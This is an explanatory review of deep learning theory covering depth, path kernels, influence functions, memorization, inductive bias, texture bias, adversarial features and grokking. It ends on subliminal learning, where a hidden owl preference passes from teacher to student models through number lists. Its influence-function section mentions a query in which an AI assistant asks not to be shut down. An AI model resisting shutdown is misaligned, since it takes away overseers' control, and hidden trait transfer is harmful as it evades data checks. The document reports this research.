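The network lost useful information when it kept too few features, but keeping too many added directions that reflected chance patterns in the sample. The best number grew or stayed the same as the training set grew. Dandi and colleagues also predicted roughly how many images each feature would need. Their predictions got the order and approximate scale right, but not the exact thresholds.

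### Which targets benefit from depth

The product x₁x₂ becomes easy after one step because the first step can already detect part of the answer. Some other targets, such as y = x₁x₂x₃, have no part that the first step can detect. This label doesn't correlate with any single input or any product of two inputs, so every entry of C is 0 on average. A deep network could easily represent the function, but the procedure gets no signal that would help it learn the function. Gradient descent that reuses the same examples can overcome some of these obstacles.

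Depth therefore helps when a target is made of simple parts and each part correlates with the label in some simple way once the network has learned the parts below it. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) analyse such a target in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*. The target takes 100 inputs and computes 10 hidden features, each a weighted sum of products of two inputs. It then combines products of two hidden features into a single number. The result is a degree-4 polynomial in the inputs, so a method with fixed features needs on the order of 100⁴ examples, or 100 million.

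A method that works in stages first finds the 10 hidden features, which takes on the order of 100^2.5, or 100,000 examples. The second stage then has only 10 variables instead of 100, so on the order of 10² examples are enough. These figures leave out constant factors, so only the gap between them is meaningful. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples. Like Neural LoFi, the method uses eigenvectors at each stage rather than gradient descent.

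### Proofs for networks trained by gradient descent

Nichani and colleagues gave an early proof that three-layer networks can learn nonlinear features with gradient descent. The network learns a target of the form g(xᵀAx), where g is applied to a weighted sum of products of two inputs. If g is a polynomial, a three-layer network needs on the order of d⁴ examples, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the degree of g. All earlier guarantees for two-layer networks required more examples as the degree rose. They also constructed a function of this form that two-layer networks can't approximate well unless they have an enormous number of neurons or enormous weights. Their training procedure, however, leaves the first layer random and updates the second with a single gradient step.

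In Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, the first layer learns too. One of their targets measures the input along √d hidden directions, applies a cubic polynomial to each measurement, adds up the results, and applies tanh, an S-shaped function. Their argument gives these scales, again without constant factors:

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 100 | What it can learn |
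|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | d² | 10,000 | The part of degree 2 |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 | 1,000 | An approximation of degree 3 |
| Two-layer network | d³ | 1,000,000 | The next terms, of degree 6 |
| Three-layer network | d^1.5 | 1,000 | The whole function |

Both networks can find the hidden directions with about d^1.5 examples. The two-layer network then has only its last layer left to train, so it has to fit a complicated function of √d variables with fixed features. The three-layer network can use its second layer to compute the sum, and then only has to fit a function of one variable.

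The proof covers a closely related class of targets and again assumes that the layers are trained in sequence, on fresh examples and with several adjustments to ordinary gradient descent. In simulations, Dandi and colleagues trained all three layers together with standard backpropagation and found signs of the same reduction to fewer variables.

Results for more than three layers are rare. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for an artificial language. A label is rewritten as s symbols, each of these as s more, and so on for L levels, with m possible rules for each symbol. The training data contain only the label and the final string.

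Suppose the symbol P can become either "AB" or "CA". Once P has been chosen, the label doesn't affect which of the two appears. So "AB" and "CA" have the same correlation with every label, and a layer that learns to predict the label from pairs of symbols will give both the same output. The next layer then receives something equivalent to P, so the problem has one fewer level.

Ren and colleagues proved that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the language from roughly mᴸ examples. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a shallow network needs about m to the power sᴸ, but no one has proved this. With three levels (L = 3), two symbols per rewrite (s = 2) and four rules per symbol (m = 4), the deep network needs about 64 examples and the shallow one about 65,536. The network in the proof has advantages that a real one lacks. It is given the boundaries of each group of symbols,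 has one layer for each level, and learns one layer at a time.

Ordinary training updates all layers together. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) tries to construct a target function that requires depth but that standard backpropagation can learn without a separate schedule for each layer.

### How later layers change earlier ones

Training one layer at a time can miss features that joint training finds. Let y = x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, where each input is again 1 or −1. The label correlates with x₃, but not with x₁, x₂ or any product of two inputs. A first layer trained alone would keep x₃ and discard x₁ and x₂.

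In joint training, a neuron's effect on the output can differ from one example to the next. If the later layers have learned to use x₃ so that this effect is proportional to x₃, the first-layer neuron effectively learns from the label y x₃. Since x₃² is always 1, y x₃ equals 1 + x₁x₂, so the label the neuron learns from now contains the product of x₁ and x₂.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, add this effect to their procedure. After the first pass through the layers, a second pass works from the top down, looking for pairs of one lower feature and one upper response whose product correlates with the label, even if neither does alone. For example, a texture like fur might matter mainly where a later layer has detected an ear. On an artificial target with hidden parts, the original procedure found only the visible parts, while the new procedure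 also found the hidden parts.

On CIFAR-10, the second version made fewer errors at every training-set size. With 5,000 images, the convolutional version came within 0.15 percentage points of the original procedure trained on 50,000. It beat gradient descent by two points with 500 images, but gradient descent was better on the largest training sets, where the backward pass closed only about half the gap between the original procedure and gradient descent. The researchers chose the settings for both methods by test error, so small differences are less reliable.

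So features that build on each other don't have to form in order from bottom to top. The vision transformers whose deeper layers settled before shallow ones are another sign of this. But the theory is still much too simple to describe such networks. It uses only simple correlations, its most complete equations describe three layers, and it doesn't cover attention.

### A transformer that learns a grammar in stages

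In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) examined attention in small transformers trained to predict the last token of sentences in an artificial language. The language is similar to the one that Ren and colleagues studied, except that a symbol can turn into either two or three others. It has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level, and its sentences are 8 to 27 tokens long.

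The varying group size makes sentences ambiguous. If a sentence ends in "a b c", all three tokens may come from one symbol, or "b c" may be a pair and "a" the end of the previous group. Similarly, someone who looked only at the nearest noun in "The keys to the cabinet" would expect "is" to follow, but the whole phrase requires "are".

The best possible method for this task is the inside-outside algorithm. Its inside pass works up from the tokens and calculates how likely each symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to rule out groups that don't fit. The algorithm ends with a probability for each possible last token.

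The transformer's error fell in steps, and Parley used probes to find out which hidden symbols were readable at each one:

| Training steps | What the prediction uses |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | The last two visible tokens, without knowing how they are grouped |
| 16,384 | Also the symbol behind the previous group, which shows where the last group starts |
| 262,144 | Two levels of rules |
| 2,097,152 | All three levels |

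Parley could calculate the expected error at these stages from the grammar. The model is in effect choosing among about 3.4 equally likely tokens in the first stage and between 2 in the second.

Early in training, the prediction relied on only the first few layers. By the end of training, in models with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract symbols Parley probed were readable by the middle of the network, and the second half gradually improved the prediction of the last token. Large language models show a similar division between middle and late layers.

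The training data strongly influenced this arrangement. When every group in the training sentences had three members, which made the grouping unambiguous, a three-layer transformer learned one level of the grammar per layer. When group sizes varied, Parley could not get a three-layer model to reach the lowest possible error, and suspects that this requires at least four layers.

Memorizing sentences can't explain the results. Parley tested the models on sentences made only of groups of three, and about 10¹⁶ such sentences are possible. The models had seen fewer than 300 million sentences by the last stage, and only about one in 8,000 of those had this structure.

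The probes show which symbols can be read from the model, but Parley did not change those symbols inside the model to see whether its prediction would change too. The match with the calculated errors is good evidence that the model uses information of this kind, but not evidence that it carries out the algorithm step by step. The grammar also explains what the model learns at each stage, but not yet how many examples a stage requires. A full-size language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, predicts every token instead of only the last, and learns from text whose grammar nobody has fully written down.

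## What "learning from examples" explains

Parley's transformer received sentences but no grammar rules, so every change that training made to its weights came from those sentences. The same is true of any network trained by gradient descent, because each change to the weights comes from the losses on training examples, although some methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step regardless of the examples. The strongest version of the claim that a network "learns from examples" is that every prediction is a sum with one term for each training example, which is exactly true for a linear model.

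### A prediction as a sum over examples

A model with two weights, both starting at zero, predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has two training examples, (1, 0) with target 1 and (1, 1) with target 3. Training ends at w = (1, 2), which fits both.

The gradient for an example is the error times the input, so each step on an example adds some multiple of that input to the weights. Weights that start at zero are therefore always a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Here

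(1, 2) = −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1)

On the new input (2, 1), the model predicts 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Comparing the new input with each training input gives the same number. The dot product of (2, 1) with (1, 0) is 2, and with (1, 1) it is 3, so the prediction is −1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 4.

The first example contributes negatively to the prediction, although its target is positive and it resembles the new input. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both examples in every step, its multiple rises to 0.2 over the first four steps, then falls to −1. It falls because the second example keeps raising both weights, which pushes the prediction for the first example, (1, 0), above its target. Each correction then subtracts a small multiple of (1, 0) from the weights.

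### The path kernel

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos derived a similar sum for deep networks. Let f(x) be the network's output, ∇f(x) the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and ℓᵢ the loss on training example i. Suppose the weights move continuously down the gradient of the total loss.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓᵢ is ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ), where ℓᵢ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, ℓᵢ′ is the prediction minus the target.
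2. The weights therefore move at the rate −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ).
3. By the chain rule again, the output on a new input x changes at the rate −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).
4. Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end, at time T, gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

K is large when the same changes to the weights would raise the output on both inputs. Summing K over the whole training run gives the path kernel. In the linear model, ∇f(x) is just x, so K is the dot product of the two inputs, and the formula recovers the multiples −1 and 2.

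A kernel machine keeps its training examples and predicts by comparing a new input with each of them. Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines and do not discover new representations of the data, although people usually suppose they do.

Real training takes steps of finite size. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, show that these steps give the formula an error that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates but disappears for linear regression. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to training on random batches and to common optimizers such as Adam, but the extended formula describes only the output averaged over that randomness. Their follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), adds corrections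 for curvature and for the noise from random batches. The mathematics therefore holds up reasonably well, and the dispute is mostly about how to interpret it.

### The similarity is itself learned

In the lazy regime the gradients hardly change, so K stays fixed and the network really does behave like a kernel machine. In ordinary training K changes along with the weights. A small network is enough to show how much this matters. Let it have two inputs and one hidden neuron with no nonlinear function, so that f(x) = v(u·x), where u holds the incoming weights and v is the outgoing weight. Then

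K(x, x′) = v²(x·x′) + (u·x)(u·x′)

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 0. If u starts at (0, 0), K is also 0, and a small training step on one input has no effect on the prediction for the other. If the labels depend only on the first coordinate and training moves u to (2, 0), K for the same pair becomes 2 × 2 = 4, so the network now treats the two inputs as similar. K now reflects what the network has learned, which is that the second coordinate doesn't matter.

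Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much this learned similarity contributes. They trained image classifiers normally for a while, then froze K for the rest of training. Freezing K after only three or four passes through the data gave less than about a third of the error of freezing it at the random start. When they froze it after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes in a full run, the result matched the fully trained network.

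Domingos's formula also differs from a true kernel machine, in which the weight on each training example is the same for every new input. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, point out that his weights depend on the input, as does his starting term f₀(x). They derive an exact version for classifiers that avoids both problems, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input. But their kernel also consists of gradients taken along the training run, so evaluating the sum requires the network's weights at every step as well as the stored examples. The formula therefore does not replace the network with its data.

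The formula also doesn't determine how far a network can go beyond its examples. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to fill in the inside of a shape from its outline. It was almost 100% accurate on shapes like those in training, but on a more complicated shape its answer overlapped with the correct one by only 51%. They then designed a network for a one-dimensional version of the task, filling the gaps between marked points in a row of 128. After training on rows with 10 marked points, it solved rows with 20 almost perfectly, with an error of 10⁻⁷. This network had learned the general rule. Both networks learned from examples by gradient descent, so the predictions of both can be written as sums over examples, and the formula can't be used to distinguish them.

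### Influence functions

An example's term in the sum also differs from the effect of removing that example from training. In the linear model, the example (1, 0) contributes −2 to the prediction on (2, 1), so deleting its term would leave 6. But a model trained from zero on the other example alone ends at w = (1.5, 1.5) and predicts 4.5, because the multiple of the remaining example drops from 2 to 1.5.

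Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of removal without retraining. For a training example z and a test example z′, the influence is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that shows how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. From right to left in the formula, ∇L(z) is the contribution to the training gradient that would disappear if z were removed, H⁻¹ converts it into a change in the weights, and ∇L(z′) converts that into a change in the test loss. Dividing I by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise without z.

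Suppose a model outputs a single number w for every input and is trained with half the squared error on the targets 1, 2 and 6. Training sets w to their average, 3. For the third example, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so the estimated change in w after removing it is −3/3 = −1. Retraining gives 1.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because the formula extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the example's weight. With 100 copies of each target, the estimate for removing a single 6 is off by 0.3%.

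The formula can fail completely when a model fits its examples perfectly. In the two-weight model, both training errors are 0, so both gradients are 0 and the formula gives 0 for every influence. But removing the first example would change the prediction on (2, 1) from 4 to 4.5.

For a network with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to invert directly. The simplest approximation replaces H with the identity, which leaves only the dot product of two gradients, much like K. A more accurate one, K-FAC, approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller tables, and EK-FAC adds a correction to it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which it rarely has. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H so that it has an inverse. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*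 (2022), the result instead estimates how the trained weights would respond to giving the example less weight, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights and predictions.

### Tracing the outputs of a large model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models previously studied this way had 300 million. One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer wants its crew to stay, and the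 next was about a man close to death in a desert.

Influence was spread across many training sequences, which Grosse and colleagues took as evidence that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a few texts. Surprisingly, they also found that a training sequence had almost no influence when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order. They searched only a fraction of the training data and considered only the MLP weights. They checked their estimates against answers to the damped question above, not against models retrained without the sequences.

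A later paper, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), did retrain models to test its predictions. Its method calculates each example's influence exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. It gives each example a weight in the loss and finds how the final test loss would respond to a small change in that weight. The random start and the order of the data are held fixed, because retraining on identical data can otherwise give a different model. The researchers removed random sets of 1% of the examples, retrained, and compared predicted with actual losses. For an image classifier the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

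This is strong evidence that the effect of small changes in the data is predictable. But the prediction requires a smooth training procedure, and standard ones often aren't smooth. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that the calculation for one query also takes about as much compute as training the model, although it then covers every possible set of removed examples. Approximations that take less compute are still used, but according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies found that their estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of changing a language model's data.

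In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found one reason for this. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one taught each fact, but it found less than 10% of the right documents when 50 did. A simple search for shared words did well throughout.

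The trouble came partly from the loss. Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains the factor 1 − p, so a token predicted with a probability of 0.99 contributes very little, even if it states the fact in question. This is a milder form of the problem in the two-weight model, where perfectly fitted examples had no influence. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks this factor, and for some methods they also scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. They then tested the changes on an existing set of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. A larger fall in accuracy means the method had found documents that mattered more.

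| Method | Fall in accuracy, original scores | Fall in accuracy, improved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK (new loss only) | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

### What the influential examples contain

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, looked at what influential examples have in common with the output. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text after removing every sentence their filters matched to a chosen property. One property was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs, while its counterpart trained on the filtered text did so in only 54%, close to guessing, so the removed sentences had taught the model this rule.

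They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. The share was 86% for phrases like "There are few cars" and 51% for words like "anymore", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Most of the other sentences were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help, because it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun.

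Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence in which name matching found both places. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common. In models trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. One reason is that removal sometimes helped. For instance, a model could more easily pick "Prague" as the Czech capital with "Warsaw" gone.

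Even for the 261 facts that a model learned only when trained with the removed sentences, just 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned only one. Some of this comes from the method, which favours very short sentences. But it also fits other evidence that models partly learn which answers are common. A model can therefore learn a fact from examples that don't state it.

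### Verbatim memorization

Sometimes a single training text accounts for an output almost word for word. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues exactly as the passage does. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a common version, in which the model is given 32 tokens and must reproduce the next 32 by always choosing the most likely token. However, a model can often complete boilerplate or a list of consecutive numbers without having stored that particular text, and many of the code samples in that study were boilerplate.

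Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that repeating a text during training reliably makes it easier to extract, and that removing duplicates reduces memorization and often improves the model. Much weaker signs of memory than reciting a passage can appear after very few repetitions. *Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases into the training data and found that models began to give the inserted version a higher probability than the other after as few as four copies.

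Larger models memorize more, and after fewer repetitions. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues in which the memorized share grew in proportion to the logarithm of model size. If going from 1 to 10 billion parameters added two percentage points, then going from 10 to 100 billion would add about two more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models with 1 billion parameters memorized less than models with 3 billion trained under the same conditions. The models also recalled text much better near the beginning of a repeated excerpt than at random points within it.

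Whether a model memorises a passage depends on the loss as well as on repetition and model size. *Apertus* (2025) trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model is never trained to predict an entire passage in sequence. The training data included book excerpts inserted up to 128 times. When later prompted with up to 5,000 tokens of an excerpt, neither model reproduced the text that followed any better than the baseline.

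## What "learning from examples" leaves out

The loss, along with the examples, helped determine what Apertus memorized. Examples alone don't determine how a network will treat new inputs either, because many different networks can fit the same examples. Something else has to determine which of them training produces.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image in the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset a random label from the ten classes. They left the network and the training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, still learned the assigned label for all 50,000 training images. It scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but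 it scored 85.8% on the test images.

The networks also fitted the training labels when noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels.

Both networks fit their training labels perfectly, so a perfect fit can't explain why a network does well on new images. Unlike random labels, the true labels contain patterns that carry over to new images. But a network could also fit the true labels by storing each image separately, and the random-label experiment shows that it has the capacity to do so. Inductive bias is whatever steers training towards one solution over another when both fit the data.

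One candidate is regularization, which means deliberate measures against memorizing, such as shrinking the weights a little at each step (weight decay) or training on randomly cropped images. These measures raised Inception's test score only from 85.8% to 89.1%. The architecture mattered far more. Without those measures, three networks fitted the true labels perfectly and scored very differently on the test images:

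| Network | Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% |

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers explanations based on simplicity. It concludes that because the networks can represent extremely complicated functions, any preference for simple ones has to come from how training selects among them.

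*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the weights of a network trained on random labels still align with the main directions along which the images vary. This alignment can speed up later training on a new task, although the last layers sometimes specialize so much that they slow it down.

### Simple patterns first

The usual reply to the random-label experiment is that gradient descent finds simple patterns before complicated ones. Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, describe an experiment that compared a network during training with a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the inputs. The linear classifier accounted for all of the network's accuracy until the network had nearly reached the best accuracy possible for a linear classifier.

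Simple patterns predict most true labels but not random ones, so a network has less to memorize when the labels are true. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. The networks fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so they were still learning the real patterns that remained.

For a linear model, "simple" has an exact meaning, which is that the squares of the weights have the smallest possible sum. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, the input (2, 1) with target 5. The weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all fit, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent from zero can only add multiples of the input (2, 1), so it stops at the weights (2, 1). Their squares sum to 5, the smallest total of any pair that fits, compared with 6.25 for (2.5, 0) and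 25 for (0, 5). The loss has no term that favors small weights, so this preference comes from starting at zero and following the gradient.

Simplicity has no equally clear definition for deep networks. Without one, the claim that networks learn simple patterns first can mean only that they first learn what is easy for them.

The preference can also hinder learning. Theodosis describes two sets of data that a network could represent equally easily. In one, a simple rule gives many of the right answers, and training settles on that rule and has trouble leaving it. The extreme case is parity, where the label is the product of an unknown subset of the inputs, like the product x₁x₂x₃ that gave Neural LoFi no signal. With 100 inputs, 200 examples are enough to identify the subset by solving a system of equations. But the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number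 of inputs, so the network doesn't learn the rule.

### Texture or shape

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur. A network could classify most of ImageNet by either shape or texture, and its score on ordinary photographs would hardly show which one it used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and convolutional networks (CNNs) assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

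Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which is the network with detectors for curves, wheels and dog heads. A network can therefore have detectors for the parts of an object and still classify the object mostly by its texture.

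Networks can also classify many ImageNet photographs by texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, without information about how the patches fitted together. The right class was among its top five answers for 70% of the photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained on these images, the patch network reached only 10%, while ResNet-50 reached 79%. ResNet-50 also now chose the shape for 81% of the images in which shape and texture conflicted.

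Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data won't remove it. The result for repainted images counts against this, at least as measured by the score, because the architecture was the same in both cases.

The score itself has serious problems. It divides the shape answers by the shape and texture answers together, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when convolutional networks could choose from all their usual classes, their top answer matched the shape in only 4% of these images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters. People also often disagreed about which textures they saw. In a new set of images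 that kept shapes and textures separate and made both clearer, the same networks recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict altogether. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

| What the researchers disrupted | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
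|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | 80% | | |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid | 83% | | |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 28% | 62% | 76% |

They conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, such as pieces of an outline, and that better training reduces this reliance. But by their own measures, the smoothing left about half the texture in place, so the 80% is weak evidence that texture hardly matters. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since in both a conventionally trained network depends heavily on small regions and much less on how these fit together.

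Models that combine vision and language choose shape more often. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the original conflicting images, and most chose the shape 53% to 74% of the time. Changing only the wording of the question moved the score between 49% and 72%. They also compared 11 models with the models' own vision networks: two relied on shape significantly more, two significantly less, and seven showed no significant difference. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) repeats a claim from this research that such models rely on shape more than the vision networks inside them do, but these direct comparisons are less clear.

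More recent results are still mixed. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* found that randomizing textures did not affect how well its probes told an object from its background in several recent models, so shape alone was enough for that task. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), which used images of 3D objects from many angles, still describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which paired images are made of the same local pieces in different arrangements and a model gets credit only if it recognizes both objects.

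Some networks predict human brain activity well, and many researchers took this as a sign that the networks recognize objects in a similar way to the brain. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes this success to texture instead, and notes that networks that recognize objects better don't reliably predict brain activity better. An earlier experiment by Loke, Soerensen and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024), supports the same idea. They recorded electrical brain activity from 57 people who looked at photographs and at scrambled versions that kept the textures but no recognizable objects. Network activations on the scrambled versions predicted the brain's responses to the original photographs nearly as well as activations on the photographs themselves did.

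One weakness of this experiment is that another network, VGG-19, generated the scrambled images, which may have favoured features that networks share. Sharing textures also doesn't make the two kinds of vision alike. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) found that the networks usually rated as better models of the visual system don't represent textures in a more human-like way.

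### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see both the texture and the shape that a network might learn from a photograph. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that photographs also contain predictive patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. The researchers argued that these alterations often use patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

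To test this, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class at random, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63% right, compared with 95% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

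In a second version, all images in a class were given the same new label, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like would then call ordinary dogs frogs. The new network still labelled 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the invisible patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that traces of the visible patterns had leaked into the first version and accounted for part of the 63%, but this leakage explains much less of the second result. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without hidden predictive patterns, so such patterns don't explain all adversarial examples. Still, someone looking through a training set of photographs sees only some of what a network can learn from it.

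### Adding numbers as angles

Sometimes the examples contain only questions and answers, and the network has to find its own method. Modular addition is addition in which the count starts again at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer on this kind of sum with 113 in place of 12. Each training example was a pair of numbers with their answer, such as 50 and 80 with 17. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

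The trained network treated each number as an angle. The 12-hour clock shows how the method works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine and combines them with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

For 9 and 5, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is 1 when c is correct and smaller otherwise.

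One clock gives only a narrow margin, because the neighbouring answer 3 is just 30° off and scores 0.87. Adding a second clock, on which each number counts for 150°, widens the margin. On that clock the answer 3 is 150° off and scores −0.87, so its total over both clocks is 0. The correct answer totals 2, and the best wrong answers total 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five such clocks with different speeds.

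Several tests supported this description. A formula based on the five clocks explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five clocks from the output ruined the network's answers, and removing everything else slightly improved them.

Before it used this method, the network memorized the training pairs. It fitted them within about 1,400 steps but still got most other pairs wrong. It solved the rest only after roughly 10,000 steps, a delay known as grokking. The clocks had been forming gradually in the meantime, and weight decay then removed the memorized answers. When the network was trained on the same examples without weight decay, it never learned to solve the other pairs.

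The architecture also affects which procedure a network learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on modular addition and found that some of them instead averaged the two points on the circle and worked out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. This procedure was typical when attention gave every position a fixed, equal weight. A person with only the list of sums could not tell which procedure a network would learn.

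### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model, the "teacher", standing instructions to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Lists from a teacher without the owl instructions had no such effect.

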